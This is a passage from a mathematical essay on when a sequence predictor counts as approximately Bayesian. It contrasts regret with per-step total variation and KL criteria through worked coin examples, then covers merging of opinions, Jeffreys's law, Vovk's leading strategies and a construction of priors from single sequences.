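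The coin determines which forecaster predicts better. If more than about 52.5% of the tosses are ones, $p$ has the lower total loss, so its regret is negative.

### Rare large errors

Suppose $p$ matches the fair-coin mixture except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it gives a one probability 0.99. Each of these errors adds 2.33 bits to expected regret, so the 20 errors in the first million steps add 46.6 bits. Regret over those steps would be 113 bits if all 20 outcomes were zeros and about −20 bits if all were ones. The absolute value of regret therefore grows sublinearly on every sequence.

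Yet the total variation is 0.49 at each of those steps, and there are infinitely many of them. So this predictor meets a very strict form of the regret criterion but fails any per-step criterion that requires total variation or KL divergence to go to zero.

Game theorists have names for both the standard this predictor fails and the one it meets. Miller and Sanchirico, in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, use "weak merging" for predictions of the next observation that converge at every step. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, introduce "almost weak merging", which allows exceptions at a set of steps whose share of all steps goes to zero. Almost weak merging suits an agent whose decisions all matter about equally, but it is a poor guarantee for one whose few important decisions might fall on the exceptional steps.

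Ryabko uses errors of this kind to show that a predictor that converges at every step can lose that property when averaged with another predictor, whereas low regret is preserved. In the example, every observation is a one and the reference predictor is certain of this. Predictor A assigns probability $t/(t+1)$ to a one at step $t$, so its predictions converge to the reference's and its regret grows only like $\log t$. Predictor B is certain of a one except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where it assigns a one probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. The two are averaged with equal prior weights, as a Bayesian with two hypotheses would do.

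By step 65,536, B has 99.8% of the posterior weight because of its past predictions. The average therefore gives a one probability 0.006, although A alone would have given it 0.99998. Even including its large loss at that step, the average has lost 15.4 bits in total, while A has lost 16.0. Averaging a predictor with any other at equal weights adds at most one bit to its total loss, so it can't turn sublinear regret into linear regret, but it can destroy per-step convergence.

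### A zero in the wrong place

In the third example, the mixture assigns probability $1/t^2$ to a one at each step $t \ge 2$, regardless of the history. The predictor $p$ agrees with the mixture at step 1 and assigns probability zero to a one at every later step. The total variation distance between them is $1/t^2$ at each step $t \ge 2$, and these distances sum to about 0.645 over an infinite run. A finite sum is a stronger condition than convergence of the distance to zero.

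The probability that a one has not appeared from step 2 through step $n$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^n\left(1-\frac1{t^2}\right)=\frac{n+1}{2n},$$

which tends to 1/2. With probability 1/2, then, a one eventually appears and $p$'s log loss becomes infinite. In the other half of cases $p$ does slightly better than the mixture, and its regret tends to −1 bit. Expected regret is infinite from step 2, because a one already has probability 1/4 there. The example defeats the per-step criterion in total variation, even in the version that requires the errors to have a finite sum.

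Mixing in a small share of the uniform distribution, which Chlon and colleagues call a safe-code floor, fixes this problem. With a share of $1/t^2$ at step $t$, $p$ assigns probability $1/(2t^2)$ to a one, and its expected regret over an infinite run falls from infinity to about 0.2 bits. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) instead adds a condition. Two forecasters count as agreeing on a sequence only if a certain distance between their forecasts has a finite sum and no observation is one that just one of them had ruled out.

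A common predictor, the maximum-likelihood plug-in, has the same defect. A *plug-in predictor* estimates one best hypothesis from the data and predicts as if it were true. For a coin, the maximum-likelihood plug-in sets the probability of a one to the observed frequency of ones so far. After $n$ tosses, this differs from Laplace's rule by at most $1/(n+2)$, on any sequence. But if only one side has appeared, the plug-in assigns probability zero to the other, so its loss becomes infinite when the other side appears. If Laplace's mixture generates the data, this happens within ten tosses with probability 9/11.

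Chlon and colleagues studied the same problem with four symbols. After one example, the plug-in predictor always gives some symbols probability zero, and after 16 examples it still did so in 75% of their test contexts. When they averaged a language model's predictions over different orders of the examples, the result stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian predictor throughout. Regret differs sharply between the two predictors when there are few examples, while the difference in total variation shrinks as examples accumulate.

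Assigning probability zero can also make predictions permanently worse when a predictor is averaged with others. In another of Ryabko's constructions, $p$ copies a fair coin but assigns probability zero to a one at a sparse set of steps. If those steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total variation averaged over steps still goes to zero. If we average $p$ with a coin whose probability of a one is 1/3, $p$'s posterior weight drops to zero as soon as a one appears at one of those steps. From then on, the mixture assigns probability 1/3 to a one, so its total variation from the fair coin stays at 1/6.

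A predictor whose probability floor falls too quickly can have vanishing KL divergence from the mixture without having sublinear regret on every sequence. Suppose $p$ gives the rare outcome probability $2^{-t}$ instead of zero. Its KL divergence from the mixture is about $1/t$ for large $t$ and goes to zero whatever the history. But if the data do not come from the mixture and the supposedly rare outcome occurs at every step from the second on, $p$'s regret after a thousand steps is about 483,000 bits.

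### Errors that shrink

In the fair-coin example, $p$ could assign probability $0.5+\delta_t$ to a one, where the error $\delta_t$ shrinks over time. If $\delta_t = 1/(4\sqrt t)$, the KL divergence is about $0.18/t$ bits. Expected regret is 2.6 bits after a million tosses and keeps growing in proportion to $\ln n$. If $\delta_t = 1/(4t)$, the divergence is about $0.18/t^2$ bits, and expected regret never exceeds 0.33 bits.

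Both rates give sublinear regret, and so does any other rate at which expected KL divergence goes to zero, provided that it is finite at every step. To see this, choose any small $\varepsilon$. From some step $T$ on, every expected divergence is below $\varepsilon$. If $C$ is the sum of the expected divergences before $T$, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi[R_n(p)]}{n}\le \frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon.$$

The first term vanishes as $n$ grows, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, so vanishing expected KL divergence implies the regret criterion in expectation. The converse is false, as the predictor with rare large errors shows.

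The word "expected" is essential here. Let $p$ match the fair coin except while every toss so far has been a one, when it gives another one probability $2^{-2^t}$ at step $t$. This opening run ends with probability one, after which $p$ and the mixture always agree, so the KL divergence goes to zero on almost every sequence. But if the run lasts until step $t$, the divergence there is about $2^{t-1}$ bits, and the run lasts that long with probability $2^{-(t-1)}$. Each step therefore adds about one bit to the expected regret, which grows linearly, and almost all of it comes from histories that an agent will almost certainly never see.

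The two rates of shrinkage differ in whether regret is bounded or merely sublinear. With an error of $1/(4\sqrt t)$, $p$'s per-step predictions converge to the mixture's in both total variation and KL divergence, but its cumulative regret eventually exceeds any finite budget of the kind that Li and Teng impose. For a fair coin and errors that depend only on $t$, regret is bounded exactly when the squared errors have a finite sum.

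Vovk's theorem on merging explains why it matters whether the sum is finite. If the sum is infinite, bettors have a strategy that will eventually make one of them infinitely rich, which discredits one of the two forecasters. If the sum is finite and neither forecaster has ruled out an observed outcome, a bettor can discredit one forecaster only if another bettor can discredit the other forecaster. Even when the sum is infinite, discrediting a forecaster can take a very long time. The geometric mean of the two bettors' capitals reached 100 after 3,670 tosses with the constant error of 0.05, but it takes more than $10^{63}$ tosses with an error of $1/(4\sqrt t)$.

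*The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that if two predictors agree about which long-run events are possible, their next-step predictions converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt t$, except on a vanishing share of steps. Conversely, convergence at a rate of $1/t$ guarantees that agreement. The two errors used here shrink at these two rates, and $p$ and the fair coin agree about which long-run events are possible only when the error shrinks at $1/t$.

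### Negative regret

The last example moves outside the mixture's class. The observations are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, for 1,000 steps, and the mixture is Laplace's. The rival is a first-order Markov version of Laplace's rule, which keeps separate counts for tosses that follow a zero and tosses that follow a one and applies Laplace's rule to each set of counts. It takes only a few steps for the second set of predictions to become nearly certain and right. The total losses are

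$$L_{1000}(\xi)=\log\frac{1001!}{500!\,500!}\approx 1{,}004.7,\qquad L_{1000}(p)=1+\log 501+\log 500\approx 18.9.$$

The Markov version's regret is therefore about −986 bits. At the last step, Laplace's rule assigns probability 0.4995 to a one and the Markov version assigns 0.998, so the total variation distance is 0.4985. The KL divergence at that step is 3.5 bits, and it grows with the length of the sequence. The KL divergences over the whole sequence sum to about 2,800 bits.

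Under the one-sided regret criterion, the Markov version is approximately Bayesian relative to Laplace's mixture on this sequence. Their only similarity here is that the Markov version does no worse, so the example shows that the one-sided criterion doesn't test whether a predictor resembles a mixture. The Markov version is also a realistic alternative, since its expected regret on a thousand tosses of a fair coin is only about 3 bits, which comes from estimating two probabilities instead of one.

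If Laplace's mixture had generated the data, a rival's chance of being $c$ bits ahead would be at most $2^{-c}$. *Ville's inequality*, which Vovk uses to calibrate his bets, extends this bound to the rival's chance of ever being that far ahead. For the Markov rule's lead of 986 bits, that chance is less than one in $10^{296}$. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that a code designed after seeing the data can compress them to almost nothing, but the Markov rule gained its lead without knowing in advance that the sequence would alternate.

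Large negative regret is therefore strong evidence that the mixture's class leaves out something important. A Bayesian can fix this by using a mixture over a larger class. In *Characterizing predictable classes of processes*, Ryabko describes versions of Laplace's rule for sources with any fixed length of memory, and a weighted average of them that predicts every source whose statistics do not change over time. Even an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and its first-order Markov version would have lost at most 19.9 bits on the alternating sequence.

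Negative regret also arises in ordinary statistical practice. Suppose a simple model predicts better than a complex one over the first 1,000 observations, by a total of 100 bits, and the complex model predicts better from then on. A mixture of the two never has a lower total loss than the better of them, so in the long run it keeps none of that 100-bit advantage. A predictor that uses the simple model first and then switches can keep all of it, minus the extra loss from not knowing in advance when to switch. If the predictor gives a switch at step $t$ a prior weight of $1/(t(t+1))$, that extra loss is about 20 bits, so its regret is about −80 bits.

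*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) explains that when no finite-dimensional model is exactly right, the ordinary mixture converges more slowly than a switching predictor because it cannot use the simpler models' early advantage. The switching predictor in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) is itself a Bayes mixture, with schedules for switching between models as its hypotheses, so one Bayes mixture can outperform another. The deficit can even be linear, since for some classes every mixture over the class has linear regret against the best hypothesis, although some other predictor does not.

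### Does a two-sided version repair this?

On the alternating sequence, the Markov version's regret per observation tends to −1 bit. The two-sided criterion excludes the Markov version because it requires this value to go to zero. Excluding it is right if "approximately Bayesian" means resembling a particular mixture, but odd if the phrase is meant as praise, since the Markov version fails only because it learned the pattern.

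But equal losses do not guarantee similar predictions. On the same alternating sequence, let $p$ give a one probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.3125 at even steps. Every odd step is a zero, which $p$ gives probability 0.8, and every even step is a one. The probabilities $p$ gives to each zero and the one after it multiply to 1/4, the same as for two tosses of a fair coin. After 1,000 steps, $p$ has lost exactly 1,000 bits and Laplace's rule has lost 1,004.7. Regret per observation goes to zero, so $p$ meets the two-sided criterion on this sequence, but its total variation from Laplace's rule keeps alternating between about 0.3 and 0.19.

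Vovk's geometric-mean forecast shows what has gone wrong. Treated as a predictor in its own right, its total log loss is

$$\frac{L_n(p)+L_n(\xi)}{2}-\sum_{t=1}^n\log\frac1{H_t}.$$

In this example the sum is about 51 bits, so the geometric mean does roughly 50 bits better than either predictor. In general, if two predictors have nearly equal losses and keep disagreeing, a third predictor beats both by an amount that grows linearly. Nearly equal losses therefore imply agreement only when both predictors are good. The two-sided criterion compares $p$ only with the mixture, so it doesn't distinguish two good predictors from two equally bad ones.

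Requiring low two-sided regret on every sequence does not ensure that $p$ approaches the mixture either. Suppose $p$ makes the lopsided predictions only while the tosses have alternated perfectly from an opening zero, and copies Laplace's rule forever after the first departure. Its regret is then within six bits of zero on every sequence of 1,000 tosses and grows at most logarithmically after that. Yet on the alternating sequence, $p$ never approaches the mixture. The mixture gives the first 1,000 tosses of that sequence a probability of about $2^{-1005}$, and total losses place almost no constraint on what a predictor does after histories that improbable. Ensuring closeness after such histories requires a per-step criterion that applies after every history.

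Two-sided comparisons can still be informative on sources outside the class. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences of paired symbols in which each member of the pair followed its own Markov chain. They then shuffled the labels of the pairs, which broke the assumption of two independent chains. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor's expected loss on the next symbol was 2.299 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. Given enough data, a predictor that did not assume two independent chains would have reduced this excess to zero, and any such improvement would have satisfied the one-sided criterion. The transformer instead had almost exactly the same excess as the Bayesian predictor, which is better evidence that the two resemble each other than an equally good score within the class would be.

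*On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* defines several ways predictions can converge to a true source, and Ryabko's book has a diagram showing which imply which. The table below does the same for closeness to a mixture and regret against it. In the first nine rows the mixture generates the data, and in the last three the data can be any sequence.

| If $p$ has | does it follow that $p$ has | Answer | Reason |
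|---|---|---|---|
| KL and TV within a fixed tolerance at every step | sublinear expected regret? | No | Constant error: 7,250 bits in a million steps |
| Finite expected KL that goes to zero | sublinear expected regret? | Yes | The average of a vanishing sequence vanishes |
| Finite expected KL that goes to zero | bounded expected regret? | No | Error of $1/(4\sqrt t)$ on a fair coin |
| KL that goes to zero with probability one | sublinear expected regret? | No | Huge errors during an opening run of ones |
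| TV errors with a finite sum | finite expected regret? | No | Probability zero where the mixture gives $1/t^2$ |
| TV that goes to zero with probability one, and a fixed floor under its probabilities | sublinear expected regret? | Yes | With a floor, small TV implies small KL |
| Sublinear expected regret | expected average TV that goes to zero? | Yes | Pinsker's inequality |
| Sublinear regret on every sequence, in both directions | TV that goes to zero at every step? | No | Large errors at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, ... |
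| Regret below a fixed bound on every sequence | TV that goes to zero with probability one? | Yes | Ryabko's result for a constant $c_n$ |
| KL that goes to zero after every history | sublinear regret on every sequence? | No | Probability $2^{-t}$ for an outcome that keeps occurring |
| Sublinear or negative regret on one sequence | average TV that goes to zero on that sequence? | No | Markov version of Laplace's rule on 0, 1, 0, 1, ... |
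| Sublinear regret on every sequence, in both directions | average TV that goes to zero on every sequence? | No | Lopsided predictions while the tosses alternate |

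## Must every good predictor come to agree with the Bayes mixture?

The predictors that kept disagreeing with the mixture in these examples either incurred extra log loss as a result or faced data to which the mixture assigned very low probability. In the realizable case, the general reason is that two predictors with low total loss must make nearly the same predictions at most steps, and the Bayes mixture has low total loss. An agent can therefore come to agree with the mixture by predicting well, whatever computation it performs.

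### Low loss forces agreement

Suppose a hypothesis $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$ generates the observations. A competent predictor $p$ is close to $\mu$ on average, and so is the mixture $\xi$. To conclude that $p$ and $\xi$ are close to each other, we need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. The *squared Hellinger distance* is one minus the Hellinger integral:

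$$h^2(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\Big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\Big)^2=1-\sum_a\sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}.$$

Up to a constant factor, $h$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of square roots, so it does obey the triangle inequality. It is also easy to compare with KL divergence, measured here in nats:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=-2\sum_a P(a)\ln\sqrt{\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}}\;\ge\;-2\ln\sum_a\sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}\;\ge\;2h^2(P,Q).$$

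The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, and the second because $-\ln x\ge 1-x$. So $h^2$ is at most half the KL divergence.

The triangle inequality gives $h(p_t,\xi_t)\le h(p_t,\mu_t)+h(\mu_t,\xi_t)$. Since $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$, squaring gives

$$h^2(p_t,\xi_t)\le 2h^2(p_t,\mu_t)+2h^2(\mu_t,\xi_t)\le D(\mu_t\,\|\,p_t)+D(\mu_t\,\|\,\xi_t).$$

Now take expectations under $\mu$ and add up the steps. By the chain rule, the right side becomes the two predictors' expected extra losses over $\mu$, and the mixture's is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Therefore

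$$\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[h^2(p_t,\xi_t)\big]\le D(\mu_{1:n}\,\|\,p_{1:n})+\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.$$

For example, suppose $p$'s expected extra loss over 10,000 steps is 20 nats, or about 29 bits, and the prior weight of $\mu$ is 1/1024. Then $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is about 6.93, so the expected squared distances $h^2$ add up to at most 26.93. The squared total variation is at most $2h^2$ at each step, so the root-mean-square total variation between $p$ and the mixture is at most about 0.073. If the extra loss is still 20 nats after a million steps, the bound falls to about 0.0073.

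The derivation uses only one fact about $p$, its expected extra loss. A lookup table, a neural network and a hand-written rule with the same extra loss all get the same bound. The derivation also uses only the extra loss of the mixture, so it applies to any two competent predictors, even if neither is a mixture.

If $p$ is competent, the right side grows more slowly than $n$, so the average distance between $p$ and the mixture goes to zero. Every competent predictor therefore satisfies the per-step criterion, if that criterion uses total variation and averages over steps. Every competent predictor already satisfied the regret criterion in expectation.

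KL divergence needs a little more care. Suppose the mixture gives equal weight to a fair coin and to a source that always produces a one. If the second hypothesis is true and $p$ is certain of a one at every step, $p$ has no extra loss at all. But the mixture never quite rules out a zero, so $D(\xi_t\,\|\,p_t)$ is infinite at every step. This $p$ would do very badly if the coin were fair. If we require $p$ to be competent under every hypothesis in a finite class, the problem disappears, because any history is at most $1/w_\mu$ times as probable under $\mu$ as under the mixture:

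$$\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[D(\xi_t\,\|\,p_t)\big]\le\frac1{w_\mu}\,D(\xi_{1:n}\,\|\,p_{1:n})\le\frac1{w_\mu}\sum_\nu w_\nu\,D(\nu_{1:n}\,\|\,p_{1:n}).$$

Every term on the right is sublinear, so the average KL divergence also goes to zero. But because of the factor $1/w_\mu$, the bound is useful only over very long runs. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and an extra loss of 20 nats under each, the bound is 20,480 nats. Over 10,000 steps, that is more than two nats per step, which is too loose to be of much use.

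### Jeffreys's law

Two forecasters who both predict the same sequence successfully will end up making similar predictions. Statisticians call this general phenomenon *Jeffreys's law*. Dawid (1984) introduced the name in *Present Position and Potential Developments* for a result about one-step-ahead predictions, in a passage that Vovk (2024) quotes in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*. The name refers to Harold Jeffreys's 1938 remark that once a law has fitted a large body of data without systematic discrepancy, further inferences from it become nearly certain "whether the law is true or not". Dawid admitted that the name relies on a distorted reading of this remark.

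Vovk traces the idea to the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 described how two people's predictions become more alike as they see more binary data. Bayesian statisticians came to value such results for giving personal probabilities a degree of objectivity, since people with different priors could still end up agreeing. This agreement also raises the triviality question, because if everyone who predicts well ends up with the same predictions, we cannot tell from the predictions who reached them by Bayes' rule.

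### The next observation and the whole future

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. It gives a condition under which a learner comes to agree with the true source about the entire infinite future, not just the next observation. The condition is *absolute continuity*: the learner must give positive probability to every event, including events about the infinite long run, that has positive probability under the source. The total variation between the two forecasts of the whole future then goes to zero with probability one under the source.

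QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem using a likelihood ratio. For a mixture $\xi$ and one of its hypotheses $\mu$, the ratio is $Z_n=\mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})$, which equals the posterior weight of $\mu$ divided by its prior weight. If the mixture generates the data, the expected change in $Z_n$ is zero at every step. A non-negative quantity with this property must converge to a finite limit, and under $\mu$ that limit is positive. The probability $\mu$ gives to a future sequence, divided by the probability $\xi$ gives it, equals the later value of $Z$ divided by its present value. Once $Z$ has almost stopped changing, this ratio is close to one for nearly all futures, so the two forecasts nearly coincide.

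Positive prior weight on the truth guarantees absolute continuity, so the mixture always merges with the truth in this strong sense, but a competent predictor need not. In the sunrise example, suppose the mixture gives half its weight to the hypothesis that the sun rises every day and half to Laplace's coin mixture. After $n$ sunrises, its probability that the sun will rise every day forever is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which approaches one as $n$ grows. Laplace's rule gives the next $m$ sunrises probability $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows, so it gives an endless run probability zero for every $n$.

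After five thousand years of sunrises, the two therefore disagree almost completely about the whole future. But their probabilities for tomorrow differ by less than one in 1.8 million, and Laplace's rule has lost only 14.4 nats in total. The disagreement matters only over horizons about as long as the record. After $n$ sunrises, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half that the sun will rise on all of the next $n+1$ days, so someone who keeps betting on this at even odds doubles their money each time the record doubles.

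A criterion that required agreement about the whole future would thus be very strict and would exclude some competent predictors. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for such agreement, as well as sufficient. Laplace's rule fails this condition for a coin with a fixed bias, because it gives probability zero to the event that the frequency of ones converges to exactly that bias.

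Agreement about the whole future is also slow. A QuantEcon lecture simulates two Bayesians who initially give heads probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9, then watch a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. After 600 tosses, their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by only 0.011, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23. According to the lecture's formulas, the gap on the next toss takes about 700 tosses to fall to 0.01, and the gap on the whole future takes about 340,000.

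Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, studied weaker kinds of agreement to find out when players in long games and traders in changing economies learn enough to reach an equilibrium. Weak merging requires convergence only on the next observation, but this implies convergence on any fixed number of coming observations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* collects the known conditions for each kind of merging, and the table shows three of them. In each row, $\mu$ generates the data and the conclusion holds with probability one.

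| If $p$ | then $p$ comes to agree with $\mu$ about | Example that satisfies this condition but not the one above |
|---|---|---|
| gives positive probability to every event that $\mu$ considers possible | the whole future | |
| gives the observed outcomes probabilities whose ratio to $\mu$'s tends to one | any fixed number of coming observations | Laplace's rule on a coin of fixed bias |
| has sublinear extra loss over $\mu$ | any fixed number of coming observations, except at a vanishing share of steps | A fair-coin predictor with large errors at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, ... |

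The last row is Lehrer and Smorodinsky's theorem on almost weak merging, the single-sequence counterpart of the Hellinger bound. If both $p$ and the mixture have sublinear extra loss over $\mu$ with probability one, both almost weakly merge with $\mu$ and hence with each other. Almost weak merging allows disagreement at rare times, but *Learning the ergodic decomposition* notes that a sufficiently patient agent whose beliefs are accurate at all other times will still choose nearly optimal strategies.

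### A third forecaster

All these results assume a true source, and most hold only with probability one. Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, avoid both restrictions. In their game, two predictors announce forecasts, a third player, Sceptic, announces another, and then the outcome appears. Sceptic tries to have a lower total loss than the other two.

For log loss, Sceptic can announce the normalized geometric mean $g_t=\sqrt{p_t\,\xi_t}/H_t$, the forecast that beat both predictors on the alternating sequence. Whatever the outcome, Sceptic's loss on each step is the average of the other two losses minus $\ln(1/H_t)$. Since $\ln(1/H_t)\ge 1-H_t=h^2(p_t,\xi_t)$, adding up the steps gives

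$$\sum_{t=1}^n h^2(p_t,\xi_t)\le\frac{\big(L_n(p)-L_n(g)\big)+\big(L_n(\xi)-L_n(g)\big)}2.$$

The left side is the total disagreement between the two predictors, and the right side is Sceptic's average lead over them. If $p$ and the mixture keep disagreeing, Sceptic must build up a large lead over at least one of them.

The inequality also improves the earlier bound. When $\mu$ generates the data, no forecaster can have a lower expected loss than $\mu$, so Sceptic's expected leads over $p$ and the mixture are at most their expected extra losses relative to $\mu$. In the example, these extra losses are 20 and 6.93 nats, so the expected total of $h^2$ is at most 13.47, half the triangle-inequality bound. This lowers the bound on the root-mean-square total variation from 0.073 to 0.052.

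We can also bound the divergence on a single sequence with high probability, instead of in expectation. The probability that any given forecaster beats $\mu$ by more than $c$ nats is at most $e^{-c}$, so with probability at least 99% Sceptic's lead over $\mu$ is at most 4.6 nats. In that case, if $p$'s extra loss on the actual sequence was 20 nats, the total of $h^2$ on that sequence is at most 18.1, and the root-mean-square total variation is at most 0.06. So an agent that predicted well on the one sequence it observed almost certainly made predictions close to the mixture's.

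Dawid and Vovk distinguish three strengths of Jeffreys's law. In the weakest, at every sufficiently late step, either the two forecasts are close or Sceptic is far ahead of one of the predictors, but which of these is true can keep changing. In the strongest, either the forecasts converge or Sceptic's lead over one particular predictor grows without bound.

For log loss, the weak version implies the strong one, and the proof uses a Bayes mixture. For each $k$ and each of the two predictors, the proof defines an expert that copies Sceptic until Sceptic is $2^k$ nats ahead of that predictor, then copies the predictor. The expert therefore keeps its lead permanently. Each expert gets weight $2^{-(k+1)}$, and the experts are averaged by Bayes' rule. The average loses at most $(k+1)\ln 2$ nats more than the expert, which is much less than $2^k$ when $k$ is large. So if Sceptic's lead over a predictor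 reaches every level at some time, however briefly, the average's lead over that predictor tends to infinity.

The strong version fails for *absolute loss*, the distance between the forecast and an outcome of zero or one. Suppose a fair coin produces the outcomes, one predictor always forecasts 0, and the other always forecasts 1. Any forecast $f$ between 0 and 1 has expected loss $\tfrac12 f+\tfrac12(1-f)=\tfrac12$, so no third forecaster can expect to do better than these two. Sceptic's lead over each predictor has an expected change of zero at every toss, and the size of each change is bounded, so with probability one the lead does not grow to infinity. The two predictors therefore disagree as much as possible forever, and neither is discredited. The weak version still holds, because Sceptic can get far ahead of whichever predictor is currently behind, but which one is behind keeps changing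 by chance.

Absolute loss permits this because it is linear in the forecast, so a compromise between two forecasts gains nothing on average. Counting only wrong guesses doesn't force agreement either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two predictors, one who believes a coin lands on one with probability 1/3 and another who believes the probability is 1/4. Both always guess zero, so they make the same mistakes, but their probabilities never converge. The link between predicting well and resembling the mixture therefore depends partly on how predictions are scored. It holds for log loss because log loss penalizes any departure from the true probabilities.

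### Leading strategies

In the realizable case, we can judge every predictor against the true source, because a predictor's expected extra loss is exactly its expected divergence from that source. In *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk constructs a predictor that plays almost the same role when there is no true source. Vovk calls it a *leading strategy* because the losses of other predictors depend on how close their predictions are to its predictions.

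For binary outcomes, write $q_t$ and $p_t$ for the probabilities that the leading strategy and a rival give to a one, and $\operatorname{logit}(u)=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$ for the log odds. The rival's excess loss is

$$L_n(p)-L_n(q)=\sum_{t=1}^n D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)+\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\operatorname{logit}(q_t)-\operatorname{logit}(p_t)\big)(x_t-q_t).$$

The last sum is what appeared earlier as luck. If $q$ generated the data, its expected value would be zero. The leading strategy keeps it small on every sequence. It chooses its forecasts so that its errors, $x_t-q_t$, have almost no correlation with its own log odds or with those of any rival in a given class. No rival can then find much of a pattern in the errors, and Vovk proves that

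$$\Big|L_n(p)-L_n(q)-\sum_{t=1}^n D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\Big|\le\frac{\sqrt{c^2+1.8}}2\,\big(\|p\|+1\big)\sqrt n.$$

Here $\|p\|$ is the norm of the rival's log odds, treated as a function of the history. It measures how large the log odds are and how irregularly they depend on the history. The constant $c$ is the largest value that a function of norm one in the class can take.

The theorem restricts rivals through the norm. If the rival's log odds do not belong to the chosen class of functions, the norm is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. If the norm is not small compared with $\sqrt n$, the error term is as large as the losses. In the simplest class, each rival assigns the same probability at every step, its norm is the absolute value of its log odds, and $c$ is 1. For a rival that always assigns 0.95, the error term is then 330 nats over 10,000 steps, or 0.033 nats per step. If this rival's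 loss is within 20 nats of the leading strategy's, the total divergence between them is at most 350 nats and the root-mean-square total variation is at most 0.13. This bound is weaker than the one for the realizable case, but it holds on every sequence.

So any two rivals of moderate norm that do nearly as well as the leading strategy must make similar predictions. If the mixture is one of them, the other must resemble it. But a good rival need not resemble the mixture if the mixture does much worse than the leading strategy, as it can when its class leaves out an important pattern.

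Vovk also uses the result to separate two kinds of success. Some forecasts are statements about the world, which succeed if no statistical test or betting strategy refutes them, and others are decisions, which succeed if their total loss is low. Most versions of Jeffreys's law concern statements, but leading strategies extend it to decisions. These strategies seem to exist for only a narrow range of loss functions, which includes log loss.

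### Where the argument stops

The bound on disagreement contains $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, which can be large. Suppose the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, and the true hypothesis takes 5,000 bits. Then $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is 3,466 nats. Over 10,000 steps, even the improved bound allows a root-mean-square total variation of 0.59, so a competent predictor could differ greatly from the mixture throughout the run. The two would still have to agree eventually, but an agent with a limited lifetime might not run long enough for that to happen.

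The argument only requires the mixture's expected extra loss over the truth to grow sublinearly, which can happen even when the prior gives the truth zero weight. For example, the uniform prior gives a fair coin zero weight, but the expected loss of Laplace's rule is only about 3.9 nats more than the true distribution's after 10,000 tosses, less than the 6.93 nats in the main example. Lehrer and Smorodinsky show that beliefs spread around the truth, in a suitable sense, are enough for almost weak merging.

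*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the mixture includes nothing like the true source. The source produces a one with probability 2/3 until the first zero and then behaves as a fair coin, while the learner assumes a fair coin from the start. As an opening run of ones gets longer, the ratio of the learner's probability for it to the true probability falls toward zero, so the learner can't be a mixture that gives the true source positive prior weight. But the first zero takes only three tosses on average, and the learner's total expected extra loss is only 0.17 nats.

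The same thesis reports Ryabko's result that if some predictor does well on every source in a class, even an uncountable one, then some Bayes mixture over countably many sources from that class also does well in the long run. Any good predictor for the class must therefore agree with that mixture on average.

Agreement on average still allows rare large errors, like those at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which a per-step criterion applied at every step would exclude. In the main example, the improved bound allows $p$ and the mixture to differ by more than 0.5 at up to 107 steps in expectation.

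As the lopsided predictions on the alternating sequence showed, total losses barely constrain a predictor after very improbable histories, and this remains true even if the predictor must do well under every hypothesis. Suppose $p$ copies the mixture of two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, except that after an opening run of 100 ones it assigns probability 0.01 to a one at every later step, while the mixture assigns 0.8. Under either coin, the chance of such a run is at most about one in five billion, so this adds less than 0.00001 nats to $p$'s expected loss over 10,000 tosses. The averages above therefore barely distinguish $p$ from the mixture, even though their predictions differ by 0.79 at every step after that run.

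An agent's own actions help determine which histories are rare. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses merging to show that an agent learns to estimate correctly how well its own policy will do. The agent can still be badly wrong about what would happen after actions it never takes. An experimenter who chooses the history can pick one that the source, or the agent's own policy, would not normally produce.

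## Is every predictor exactly Bayesian for some prior?

Jeffreys's law guarantees agreement with the Bayes mixture only for good predictors, and only in the long run. But if we can choose the hypotheses and the prior after seeing the predictor, even a very bad predictor exactly matches some mixture from the first step.

### A mixture of single sequences

Multiplying a predictor's next-step probabilities gives a probability for every finite sequence. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, any next-step predictions also determine exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences. In *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) use this theorem as the basis for an approach in which the forecaster chooses predictions directly, without writing down a prior.

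To recover a prior from such a predictor, let each hypothesis be a single sequence $\omega$ that predicts itself with certainty. Its prior weight is $p(\omega)$, the probability that the predictor gives to that sequence. With sequences of a fixed length, the mixture's probability for an opening $x_{1:n}$ is

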